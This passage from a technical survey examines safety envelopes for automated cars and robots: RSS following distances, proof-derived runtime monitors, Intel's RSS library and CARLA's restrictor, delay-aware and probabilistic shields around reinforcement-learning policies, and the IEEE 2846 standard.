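After a cut-in, drivers let the gap recover slowly. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports live-traffic tests of cars with lane-change assistance. Some lane changes began closer to the car behind than the safe distance in a UN regulation on driver assistance. The drivers behind still reacted calmly more often than that distance would suggest, because they accepted a short gap for a while to avoid braking abruptly. The study defines hard braking as anything above 3 m/s² and describes it as uncommon on highways.

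With the values in the example, an RSS car would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more once the distance ahead became unsafe and its response time had passed, even if the other driver had left it a gap only a metre too short. A human driver would probably just lift off the accelerator. To avoid such braking, the car has to keep more than the formula's minimum distance in normal driving.

Merging from a slip road raises the same difficulty, because the car has to find a gap that satisfies RSS before the lane ends. Lin and colleagues combined RSS with a method that steers the car as if obstacles repelled it. In their simulations, the car merged in 73.5% less time and over a 53% shorter distance than with the methods they compared it against. If no large enough gap appears, under their rule the car must stop before the end of the slip road and try again from a standstill.

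## Checking and overriding a controller while it drives

In every control cycle, the sensors detect where the vehicle is and what is around it, and the controller proposes an action. The shield passes this action to the motors and brakes if it is within the envelope and otherwise sends a different one.

Suppose the example robot drives at 1 m/s towards someone standing 2.6 metres away, and its controller always proposes full acceleration. The passive margin at that speed is 2.51 metres, so the shield lets the robot accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the robot is moving at 1.1 m/s, the person is just under 2.5 metres away, and the margin has grown to 2.79 metres, so the shield replaces the proposed acceleration with braking.

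### Monitors generated from a proof

An engineer who types the margin into the shield by hand might leave out a term or forget one of the model's other assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues instead used a method called ModelPlex to derive the shield's test from the proven model. The model is too slow to run on the robot because it contains free choices and differential equations, so the theorem prover KeYmaera X first works out an equivalent test that uses only ordinary arithmetic.

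The test compares the value of each variable before and after the controller has run. It succeeds if some run of the model's controller leads from the first set of values to the second, which is the kind of claim that a diamond formula expresses. For the passively safe robot, the whole condition is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{monitor} &\equiv \text{people} \land \text{clock} \land (\text{brake} \lor \text{stay} \lor \text{drive})\\
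\text{people} &\equiv \|v^+\| \le V\\
\text{clock} &\equiv 0 \le \varepsilon \land s \ge 0 \land t^+ = 0\\
\text{brake} &\equiv a^+ = -b \land r^+ = r \land \omega^+ = \omega \land o^+ = o \land \text{same}\\
\text{stay} &\equiv s = 0 \land a^+ = 0 \land r^+ = r \land \omega^+ = 0 \land o^+ = o \land \text{same}\\
\text{drive} &\equiv a^+ = A \land r^+ \neq 0 \land \omega^+ r^+ = s \land \text{same}\\
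&\quad \land \|p-o^+\|_\infty > \frac{s^2}{2b} + \frac{Vs}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon(s+V)\right)\\
\text{same} &\equiv p^+ = p \land d^+ = d \land s^+ = s
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and a plus marks a value after the controller has run. The person's velocity is $v$, the cycle clock is $t$, and the other symbols are the same as in the robot model. The controller's decision must match one of the three branches. The robot may always brake, may stay put if its speed is zero, and may drive on if the person is further away than the passive margin. The last line requires the controller to leave the recorded position, heading and speed unchanged, so a faulty program that overwrites the speed fails the test even if its acceleration is harmless.

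The monitor allows only what its model allows. This one comes from the basic model, which has no coasting, so a controller that tried to coast past somebody ten metres away would fail the test. To allow this, an engineer would have to generate another monitor from the refined model.

If the test fails, a fail-safe action stops the robot or cuts its power. Mitsch and colleagues write that their monitors trigger this action early enough for the robot to stop in time. This is true when the controller makes a bad decision, because the monitor tests each command before it reaches the motors. It isn't always true when a person breaks the model's assumptions. If a child runs at 3.5 m/s towards a robot whose engineer set $V$ at 1.6 m/s, as in the earlier example, the "people" condition fails and the robot brakes at once. A child who starts 2.63 metres away still reaches the robot while it is moving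 at almost 0.4 m/s. The robot could have stopped in time only if the child had been at least four metres away.

This monitor checks the controller's decisions, not their effects. ModelPlex can also generate monitors that compare the robot's actual motion with the model. Such a monitor could detect weak brakes, but only once the robot was braking and already needed them.

### Correcting an unsafe action

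The simplest correction is to replace the proposed action with the fallback. The proof then has to cover only those two actions, but the ride can be rough. If the example robot is driving at 1 m/s towards someone standing 2.4 metres away and its controller keeps proposing full acceleration, the shield makes it brake fully for one cycle. The robot needs less margin at the lower speed, so the shield lets it accelerate fully for the next cycle. It then brakes for two cycles and accelerates again, and keeps alternating as it approaches.

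The shield can instead choose the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. In the same situation, the robot accelerates at 0.58 m/s² for one cycle and then brakes steadily at about 0.4 m/s². This is much smoother, but the proof has to cover every acceleration between full braking and full acceleration, as the refined version by Mitsch and colleagues does. The robot also stays at the edge of its envelope, so if the person had started walking towards it at top speed during the first cycle, the robot would have had to brake fully in the second.

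Another way is to remove the forbidden actions before the controller chooses. The controller can then pick the remaining action that best serves its purpose, if it accepts a list of allowed actions as an input. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compared this method with replacing unsafe actions after the controller has chosen them. A simulated robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, partly at random. Over 2,000 moves, a robot that chose from the allowed actions collected 50 treasures on average, compared with 41 to 43 for robots whose unsafe choices the shield replaced. It also needed more interventions, 117 compared with 85 to 91. The shields that replaced actions picked moves that took the robot away from danger, which probably explains both results.

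Cano Córdoba proved that either method can be safe and still interfere only where every other safe shield of the same type would have to. The shield that replaces actions may use any safe replacement. The theorem covers only whether the shield interferes, not how much it changes the action, so an emergency stop counts the same as a slight reduction in acceleration. An engineer who cares about comfort needs another criterion for choosing the replacement.

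### The open RSS library

Gassmann, Oboril and colleagues presented an open-source implementation of RSS in 2019. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib* project page, the library takes a list of nearby road users with their positions and movements, and returns limits on how the car may accelerate forwards and sideways. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* places the library beside the planner, and both receive data from the same sensing software. Another component applies the limits to the planner's commands before they reach the brakes and steering.

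The library calculates a separate response to each road user, then applies the strictest limit in each direction, as RSS requires. If a van drifts towards the automated car from the left while the vehicle ahead brakes, the library forbids movement to the left and requires braking.

The correct response depends on which distance became unsafe last, so the library has to keep a record of earlier cycles. Intel's *FAQ* warns programmers not to delete the objects that hold this record. A program that restarted the library just after the van crossed the danger threshold would lose it.

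The formulas also assume straight lanes of constant width, but real lanes curve and vary in width. In an example from Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, a lane four metres wide forms a half-circle with an inner radius of 50 metres, so its inner edge is 157 metres long and its outer edge 170. The library uses whichever extreme value gives the shorter distance between two vehicles, which in effect makes each vehicle larger. This keeps the calculation safe but makes the car more cautious on bends and where lanes change width.

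The library omits two of the five RSS rules: caution around hidden road users and the duty to take evasive action. The gap is most serious at junctions. If a van approaching a main road could stop at the line but its driver doesn't brake, the library still lets the car on the main road drive on, because the van is supposed to stop. Intel acknowledges that the library can't handle this. The planner can still brake, but if it relies on the library to trigger braking, the car may hit the van.

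In the CARLA simulator, one component runs the library on the simulator's own data and another, the restrictor, changes the driving commands. CARLA's *RssRestrictor.cpp*, the code of the restrictor, shows how the guarantee can weaken between a calculated limit and a command:

- **Steering.** If the library forbids movement to one side, the restrictor steers back towards the direction of the lane. The developers call this "only a very rough solution" in CARLA's reference pages.
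- **Braking.** The restrictor calculates the brake setting from the car's mass, wheel size and brake torque. The calculation has no term for grip or slope, so on a wet hill the car may brake less than RSS requires.
- **Acceleration.** The code that should limit the throttle is unfinished. A car could therefore accelerate harder than the 3 m/s² for which the safe distance in the RSS example allows.
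- **Reversing.** The restrictor applies no limits in reverse gear.

CARLA's user guide, *RSS*, warns that the car may not achieve the required limits. It suggests that a real automated car could adjust its planned path to those limits and use a control loop that runs more than a thousand times a second. Tests of RSS in CARLA therefore also test the restrictor, so a collision there does not necessarily mean that the rules are wrong.

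### Building the rules into the planner

A shield that changes only the final command leaves the plan unchanged, so if it blocks a cut-in, the planner may propose the same one in the next cycle. Intel's developers suggest feeding the limits back to the planner or using RSS to rate alternative plans. Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, runs Intel's RSS library inside its planning module.

The eRSS-RAMP planner, by Lin and colleagues, uses the RSS distances to set how far each nearby vehicle repels the car lengthwise and sideways. It then draws an S-shaped path into the other lane, with limits on where the curve may begin and end. If the gap between two vehicles is too short for the RSS distances, the car gives up the lane change.

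The design also keeps a separate RSS check on the final commands, so nobody has to prove that the planner never breaks the rules. The planner only has to produce good paths, and if it does, the shield rarely has to correct them.

The large improvements in merging that Lin and colleagues report belong to a version in which the cars communicate by radio and the other driver's car makes room:

| Planner | Merging distance | Merging time |
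|---|---|---|
| conventional, at constant speed | 300 m | 13.5 s |
| conventional, with speed planning | 160 m | 12.8 s |
| eRSS-RAMP without cooperation | 128 m | 4.8 s |
| eRSS-RAMP with cooperation | 75 m | 3.4 s |

Without cooperation, the merge was 20% shorter than with the better conventional planner, down from 53% with cooperation, but it still took less than half the time. The car averaged almost 27 m/s while merging, while the car on the main road had a target speed of 22 m/s.

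In a second simulation, a car ahead braked suddenly while a line of vehicles approached in the next lane. The constant-speed planner cut in front of the line and made those vehicles slow from 22 to 8 m/s in three seconds. Without cooperation, eRSS-RAMP slowed the controlled car to about 5 m/s before changing lanes, but with cooperation it slowed the car only to about 17 m/s. These results come from a few simulated scenes, and Lin and colleagues say that the planner still needs tests on real roads.

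### Missed objects and wrong lanes

The shield and the planner usually depend on the same sensors, so a shield can't correct for an object that the sensing software misses. The RSS library sets limits only for road users on its list. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a stationary car, and the sensing software first reports it at 40 metres. RSS would have required a gap of 68 metres. If the car reacts after half a second and brakes at the required 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at almost 13 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in time, but the library doesn't require braking that hard.

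The list can also show a road user in the wrong place. Before the library can do its calculations, other software has to match every vehicle to a lane on a map, predict its route and decide who has priority. Intel's *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps* provides an example of this software, but its developers do not claim that the example is complete or fully correct.

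An error at this stage can make the library apply the wrong formula. In the RSS examples, two cars travelling at 20 m/s must be 43 metres apart if one follows the other and 156 metres apart if they are driving towards each other. If the software mistakes an oncoming car for one going the same way, the library may treat a gap of 100 metres as safe, and the theorem does not cover this error. It also does not cover the case where the software wrongly gives the car priority over the van on the side street at a junction and the library lets the car drive on.

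Calculations inside the program can fail, so Intel's developers tell programmers to check that each one succeeded before using its result. A program that skips this check could send the brakes a meaningless limit.

### Late observations

Sensor data are always slightly old by the time the shield uses them. The formulas for robots and RSS allow for this delay by using the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can for the whole reaction time. That acceleration accounts for eight of the 43 metres in the RSS example. But if the car has been braking, the shield can rule out this acceleration from the commands it has sent since the last observation.

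*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) presents shields that start from the last observed situation, apply the vehicle's own commands since then, and consider everything other people might have done in the meantime. A shield allows an action only if the vehicle can stay safe in every situation that could now be the true one. For example, if a pedestrian can move one metre in half a second and the observation is a second and a half old, the shield has to account for the pedestrian being up to three metres from the observed position.

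Cano Córdoba proved how much the memory of past commands matters. Suppose observations are $\delta$ steps late and the vehicle remembers its last $\mu$ commands, where $\mu$ is at most $\delta$. It can be sure of staying safe only if the observed situation is at least

$$\delta - \mu + 1$$

steps from one in which it could no longer guarantee safety. With a delay of three steps, that means four steps without any memory and one step with full memory. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a vehicle with full memory may still need more room.

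He tested the shields in CARLA with the simulator's standard automated driver, which he had made more reckless. In the first test, the shielded car and another car approached a junction without signals. The shield allowed for the other car accelerating or braking at 2 m/s², or coasting, in any combination. Observations arrived up to three half-second steps late. The cars didn't collide from any of the starting positions and speeds he tried. As the delay grew, the shield intervened earlier and for longer. It often switched on and off during the same approach because the other car didn't do the worst that the shield allowed for.

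The model behind this test is crude. It divides the road into two-metre steps and, as written, counts a collision whenever both cars are equally far from the junction. The shield would therefore treat two cars that are both 50 metres away as having crashed, but would not count a collision if one car were at the junction and the other two metres short of it, although real cars in those positions might touch. The lack of collisions in the simulator is encouraging, but it is partly due to deliberate caution in the model, which overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking.

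The second test involved pedestrians at a crossing. The shield assumed they could walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction, which covers most adults but not a running child. It counted a situation as dangerous only if the car was moving faster than 2 m/s, was less than five metres from a pedestrian and was further from the crossing than the pedestrian, so a car rolling into somebody at walking pace would not have counted. With longer delays, the shield correctly began to brake earlier.

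Cano Córdoba computed the shields before the drive. Computing them for the two cars took 1.5 seconds without a delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the delay. A finer model of the road or a second pedestrian would also add many situations.

The simulated car occasionally reached situations where the shield had no safe action, because the grid only approximated the car's motion. Nothing went wrong, but the shield's behaviour in those situations is undefined. The robot monitor of Mitsch and colleagues avoids this problem because braking is always one of its options. An engineer could add the same fallback to the shield, but it would no longer come with a proof.

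Shields that allow for the worst case can be very cautious, so Cano Córdoba also built a probabilistic one for automated parking. It overrides the controller only when the risk of hitting a pedestrian exceeds a threshold. The car then brakes less often for people who are unlikely to step in front of it, but the shield guarantees only a limit on the risk of a collision.

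## Learned driving policies tested inside safety envelopes

The controller inside a shield is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network drives in a simulator, gaining points for speed, comfort or reaching its destination and losing points for crashing, and the training software adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored better.

It might seem that a large enough penalty for crashing would make the shield unnecessary. A year before RSS appeared, its inventors explained why it would not. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, suppose that an ordinary manoeuvre earns between −1 and 1 and an accident earns $-r$. If a fraction $p$ of manoeuvres end in an accident, accidents lower the average reward by $pr$. When $pr$ is small, the network can gain more by overtaking recklessly than it loses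 in accidents, so $r$ has to be much larger than $1/p$. But the variance of the reward is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \approx p r^2,$$

which is larger than $r$ itself. For one accident in a billion manoeuvres, the penalty has to exceed a billion points. The standard deviation of the reward is then over 30,000 points, although ordinary manoeuvres differ by two points at most, and the training software has to estimate from samples which behaviour scores better. It would also have to wait a billion manoeuvres, on average, for its first accident. The merge in their experiment takes about 25 seconds, so a billion merges would take almost 800 years of simulated driving.

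They therefore let the network learn only part of the driving. It outputs "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for whether the car should give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. A non-learned planner turns the desires into a path for the next second, subject to hard constraints such as not leaving the road or coming close to another vehicle's predicted position.

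The test was a double merge, where vehicles join from both sides and some on each side have to cross to the other. The network was trained first to imitate human drivers and then in a simulator against copies of itself. One group of cars kept a fixed policy while the other group learned, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used proprietary software, call the result a demonstration, and report no collision figures or comparison with another method. Their constraints are also weaker than RSS because they cover predicted positions over only one second. At their assumed speed of 16 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs four seconds to stop, so a path with no collision in the next second may still lead to a collision the car can't avoid.

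Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021), in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work in a similar way for merging traffic. Their network chooses the planner's mode, and the planner is responsible for safety. They report that all the manoeuvres were collision-free. The network also learned to recognise cooperative drivers from their recent movements, which made driving faster and more comfortable. If it mistakes a stubborn driver for a cooperative one, the planner's constraints still apply, so the drive should be slower and less comfortable but still safe.

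### Crashes during and after training

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer applied shields derived from proofs to reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models with unknown quantities, such as the slope of a railway track.

Controllers for trains, a robot and an aircraft were trained under three conditions: without a shield, with a fixed shield that keeps its cautious starting assumptions, and with an adaptive shield that relaxes them as measurements come in. One train carries goods back and forth over a hill, and another has to stop at a station on a different track each time. The robot has to find a bridge over a river at night with a lamp that lights only a small area, and the aircraft has to avoid another aircraft. The score in the table is the average reward per episode, and each test lasted 10,000 steps.

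| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 102.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot at the river | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
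| Aircraft | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

No controller with either shield crashed in training or testing. Without a shield, the controllers crashed between 90 and 1,000 times during training, which would rule out training on a real machine. Most of them became much safer with practice, but the aircraft controller crashed as often per step after training as it had on average during training.

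An engineer could train a controller without a shield in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody, but the second row shows how little a test would reveal about whether the finished controller is safe. On the irregular tracks, the unshielded train completed its 10,000 steps without a crash, as the shielded trains did. A crash-free test of that length is still compatible with a crash rate of about three in 10,000 steps.

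Other shields don't eliminate collisions. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), a learned driving policy with a shield merges onto a simulated motorway. In medium traffic it collided in 2 of 400 runs, fewer than the methods it was compared with. The paper gives the rate as 0.05, but 2 in 400 is 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, a commuter who merged twice a day would crash about once every 100 days.

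The study attributes the remaining collisions to its demanding simulated traffic and suggests better tuning of several settings, including how many steps ahead the shielding module predicts. This prediction length may explain some of the collisions. According to Feng and colleagues, most shields that analyze safety while driving guarantee it only for a limited time ahead.

Such a shield can fail if it doesn't check far enough ahead. The train from the first section, moving at 10 m/s, needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. Suppose its shield checks only one second ahead and the train is 8 metres from the point it must not pass. The train travels 7.5 metres in one second of braking, so the shield detects no violation. But the train is still moving at 5 m/s, and it passes the point at about 4.5 m/s. The invariant in the robot proofs rules this out because it covers the whole stopping distance.

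### Shields that tolerate some risk

Cano Córdoba's parking shield doesn't aim for an absolute guarantee. He tested it in Prescan, a proprietary driving simulator, on a car with a learned controller that follows a planned path through a car park. The controller operates the pedals and steering, but the shield can overrule only the pedals.

The software runs a separate shield for each pedestrian near the car. From a model of the car and the pedestrian, it calculates the probability that the car can avoid that person over a limited number of steps. It allows an action $a$ if

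$$P(\text{avoid after } a) \ge \lambda \cdot P(\text{avoid after the best action}),$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold between zero and one. If two shields have no safe action in common, the behaviour of the system is undefined. Cano Córdoba didn't encounter this, since at parking speeds full braking is nearly always safe.

The rule compares an action only with the best one available at that moment, so small losses can add up. With $\lambda = 0.99$, twenty decisions that each only just pass could reduce the chance of avoiding a collision to $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar, widely used shield does not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

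They also prove that a shield can't both keep the total risk within a limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to reach either of two junctions. Each junction offers a safe action and one that always ends in a crash, and the limit on the total risk is 50%, an unrealistic figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A policy that takes the unsafe action at only one of the junctions is within the limit, whichever junction it is. To leave both such policies alone, the shield has to allow the unsafe action at both junctions, which also allows a policy that always crashes.

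Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. The two results are compatible because this shield also requires the policy to output, with each action, a division of its remaining risk among the situations that may follow. In the example, the policy could assign all the risk to the first junction and none to the second before reaching either, and the shield would then block the fatal action at the second.

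Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are mainly concerned with shields that engineers build from estimated probabilities. If an engineer records 200 pedestrians at a kerb and none of them steps out, the estimate is zero, although the true rate could easily be 1%. A shield that uses the estimate would treat stepping out as impossible. The researchers replace each estimate with a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and the shield assumes the worst value in it. In their experiments, existing shields that relied on single estimates could violate the safety requirement, while the new shields met it. The policies inside the new shields scored better with more data.

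### What the envelope costs in progress

In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, every controller scored much worse with the fixed shield than with no shield. The adaptive shield recovered a little over half of the loss for the train on the hill and roughly 80 to 95% for the other trains and the aircraft. The robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross the river, because the shield could not learn where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot did about as well as the unshielded one.

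The adaptive shield for the trains addresses a problem that Koopman and his co-authors raised for cars: the braking a vehicle can achieve on the slope ahead is unknown. Suppose a train brakes at 5 m/s² on level track, and the steepest descent on the line reduces this by 1 m/s². A fixed shield must allow for the steepest descent everywhere, so it reserves 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s.

Suppose measurements show that the slope under the train reduces its braking by at most 0.1 m/s², and that this figure can't rise by more than 0.02 m/s² per metre of track. Over the next 12.5 metres, the slope can reduce braking by at most 0.35 m/s². That leaves at least 4.65 m/s², so the train needs only 10.8 metres to stop.

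Measurements contain random errors, so the shield takes a small risk of being wrong each time it tightens an estimate. Feng and colleagues cap the total risk per episode, at one in ten million in all the tasks except the hill. They prove that an episode is safe with a probability of at least one minus the cap. The controller learns when to use the allowed risk, but it never sees the individual measurements, since it could otherwise pick those that happened to justify a looser limit.

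The shields added at most 15% to the computing time for training. They also require expert work to write the model and prove it. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, 27 were proved automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

Cano Córdoba measured the performance loss from his parking shield compared with an automatic emergency brake, which reacts only to the expected time to a collision. He generated 20 arrangements of moving pedestrians and ran each for 20 seconds.

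| Average over the 20 arrangements | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | none |
| Use of the brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance to the goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |

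With the shield alone, the ride was smoother and the car braked less. Progress towards the goal was about the same, differing by about five metres between arrangements. The combination was worst for braking and progress, perhaps because the car had to satisfy two systems with different criteria for danger.

Cano Córdoba didn't run the car without a safety system, so the table can't show how much performance is lost by adding the shield to the bare controller. The table also leaves out the number of collisions. He explains that he designed the scenes to end in a collision unless a safety system stepped in, but this seems a good reason to count collisions.

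Some of the performance loss comes from the replacement action rather than the envelope. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the envelope or permanently stuck. For example, a robot whose shortest route leads through a blocked doorway might brake, set off and brake again without ever trying the other door.

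If the shield predicts that the robot's usual behaviour would take it out of the envelope within the next several steps, the software simulates possible routes, including the shield's own corrections, and updates the robot's estimate of which action is best. In tests on simulated grids, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path, and the method also coped with grids that differed from those in training. In theory it finds the best safe behaviour only if the model is complete, the look-ahead is long enough and nothing else moves, conditions that a corridor full of people does not meet.

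### Policies that rely on the shield

A controller trained behind a shield never experiences the consequences of the most dangerous actions it proposes. If the train's reward depends only on arriving early, the controller could propose full acceleration at every moment, and the train would still stop in time because the shield brakes when necessary. If the shield were switched off with the train 50 metres from its stopping point and moving at 10 m/s, the same controller would pass that point at 17 m/s. A controller trained without a shield would have lost reward during training for passing the stopping point.

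Feng and colleagues compare controllers that trained and drove with a shield to controllers that did both without one. To measure how much the shielded controllers relied on the shield, they would also have had to switch it off after training and count the crashes.

The network's reliance on the shield would matter most when the shield misses something, such as a pedestrian the sensing software hasn't reported. If the network has its own camera and detects the pedestrian, it might still brake, but only if it has learned to.

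An engineer can discourage a policy from relying on its shield by reducing its reward each time the shield intervenes. Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult, because a policy that never triggers the shield may be overcautious. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) instead trains a lane-changing policy towards a chosen rate of interventions. The safety cost fell to a low level at all four target rates tested (10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%), and the policy with the 5% target earned the highest reward.

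When a shield is added after training, some of the controller's actions no longer have the effect it learned. Jin and colleagues note that the controller will then act suboptimally and could need many more training episodes to adapt, so they simulate the shield's corrections while the robot is already in use.

Some researchers try to make the training itself safer instead of using a shield. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained a group of automated cars to merge among simulated human drivers in highway-env, a traffic simulator. Each car observes up to four vehicles within 150 metres and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or hold its speed. During training, the software estimates how much each car's action raises the risk of the worst outcomes above what a safe reference policy would cause. This excess is called the car's responsibility, and cars with more of it have to reduce their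 risk more, as far as they can.

Unlike RSS, *CARGO* estimates responsibility with a learned model and uses the estimate to correct a policy. In dense traffic, the method raised the success rate by 66% and lowered the crash rate by 56% compared with the best rival on each measure. These are relative changes, so if the best rival crashed in 10% of runs, the new policy would still crash in 4.4%. After training, the cars drive without the risk models. The training limits only the average safety cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still crash sometimes.

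A network can also do without a shield if engineers prove that the network itself is safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) did this for networks that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It used verification software to bound the networks' outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. The networks were provably safe as long as the aircraft manoeuvred within set limits. With looser limits, unsafe encounters became possible, though changing how the system issues advice could restore safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the logic of the robot proofs to neural networks. A network proven safe in this way cannot come to rely on a shield, because it has none, but engineers have to repeat the proof after retraining.

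### Simulated people who keep to the rules

Feng and colleagues tested their shields in simulators that satisfied the shield's model, so their theorem applied. The lack of crashes therefore confirms that the theorem is right and the software follows it, which is a useful check because a crash would have exposed a mistake. The result doesn't show that a real track changes slope as gradually as the model assumes, or that a real pilot behaves like the simulated one.

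The aircraft task shows how much can depend on such an assumption. The other aircraft may follow the avoidance system's rules and also try to prevent a collision, or it may do anything. The shield assumes the worst until it has identified the other aircraft as compliant, and then allows gentler manoeuvres. This is an attractive alternative to choosing between the robot rules, which assume the worst of people, and the RSS rules, which assume that other drivers behave reasonably. But an aircraft in the simulation is either compliant or not for the whole encounter, whereas a driver who slows down to let a car in may change his mind.

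Training a policy against copies of itself has a similar weakness. In the double-merge scenario used by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the other cars started as imitations of human drivers but then learned by the same method as the policy being trained. The cars may have developed habits that work with each other but confuse people.

The parking study is less circular, because the pedestrians in the shield's model don't move like those in the simulated scenes. Pedestrians in the scenes had random starting positions and velocities, while those in the model get a new random velocity at every step, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the modelled pedestrians lack inertia but thinks their low speeds limit the problem.

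The assumption matters more for somebody who walks in a straight line. At 1.4 m/s, an adult covers 4.2 metres in three seconds. With half-second steps, as in his earlier CARLA tests, the modelled adult's position after three seconds has a standard deviation of only about 2.4 metres in any direction. The shield would therefore calculate a chance of about 4% that the adult gets that far towards the car's path, although it is ordinary to cross a car park in a straight line. A simulation with steady walkers can reveal this kind of error if the testers count collisions.

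Training can make such errors more harmful, because it rewards a policy for using all the room the envelope allows. For example, the RSS distance can be enough even when the car in front brakes harder than assumed, provided the car behind isn't accelerating at that moment. A policy rewarded for speed will accelerate more of the time than a careful driver, so it will have this spare distance less often.

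A more informative test would make the simulated people break the assumptions by known amounts and record when crashes begin. Julian did something like this by loosening the limits on the aircraft. For cars, researchers can replay recorded traffic, as the Shanghai studies did for car-following and cut-ins. Recorded drivers can exceed the assumed limits, but they can't react to the car under test. A replayed driver will run into the back of an automated car that brakes early, even if the real driver would have slowed down.

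## Use by manufacturers, standards bodies and regulators

Someone has to set the numbers in RSS, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped regulators would do it. Mobileye has since based its own automated cars on the rules, and an engineering association has turned part of the idea into a standard. The United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations for much of the world instead mostly measures automated cars against a careful human driver.

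### Companies

Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) is the clearest first-hand account of RSS in a product. The company says RSS is the basis of its automated vehicles' driving policy, which runs on its own EyeQ chips. The software continually calculates the worst that other people might reasonably do, which takes less computing than trying to work out everything that could happen on the road.

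Mobileye also believes that a car that follows the five rules will never cause an accident. The proofs support this only in the RSS sense of "cause" and when their conditions hold. The article gives no parameter values, so readers cannot use it to calculate how far a Mobileye vehicle stays behind the car in front.

There is less evidence for 2026. Mobileye still has a page about the five rules, but it lists a standard published in April 2022 as "forthcoming", so the page is weak evidence of what the company's cars run now.

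Baidu's Apollo runs Intel's RSS library, but Apollo's open-source code doesn't show whether Baidu's own driverless taxis use the RSS check or, if they do, with what values. NVIDIA developed the Safety Force Field for its own driving software and now has a vote in the working group behind the standard listed on Mobileye's page.

### A standard without numbers

IEEE 2846 is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that lists assumptions about other road users. Intel's Jack Weast, who worked with Koopman on the analysis of RSS, chaired its working group for more than two years. When he stepped down in 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, became acting chair, according to IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022).

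The standard goes through traffic situation by situation. Certad and colleagues adapted four of its scenarios to their drone footage, and their list shows how closely the assumptions match the quantities in RSS:

| Scenario | Assumed limits on the other road user | Use in RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Driving beside somebody | sideways speed, acceleration and braking; heading; wandering within the lane | safe sideways distance |
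| Driving behind somebody | hardest braking | $b_f$ in the following distance |
| Driving with somebody behind as well | that person's greatest acceleration and weakest braking | the follower's duty to keep a safe distance |
| Somebody crossing where there is no crosswalk | speed, acceleration and braking in both directions; turning; straying from a straight line | the pedestrian's stopping distance |

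The standard requires a safety model for car following to include a limit on how hard the vehicle in front may brake, but it leaves the values in the model open. With the other values from the RSS example, a manufacturer that assumes a limit of 8 m/s² has its car keep 43 metres behind at 20 m/s, and one that assumes 4 m/s² has it keep 18 metres. Both meet the requirement, but a manufacturer whose model assumes that the front car holds its speed does not.

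The assumptions must concern reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which Certad and colleagues define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition excludes the comet in Hasuo's example, but it doesn't settle whether an emergency stop that one driver in a thousand makes is credible enough to count. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides about the draft, presents the choice as between allowing for people who might jump sideways into the road at any moment and relying on experience of what people usually do.

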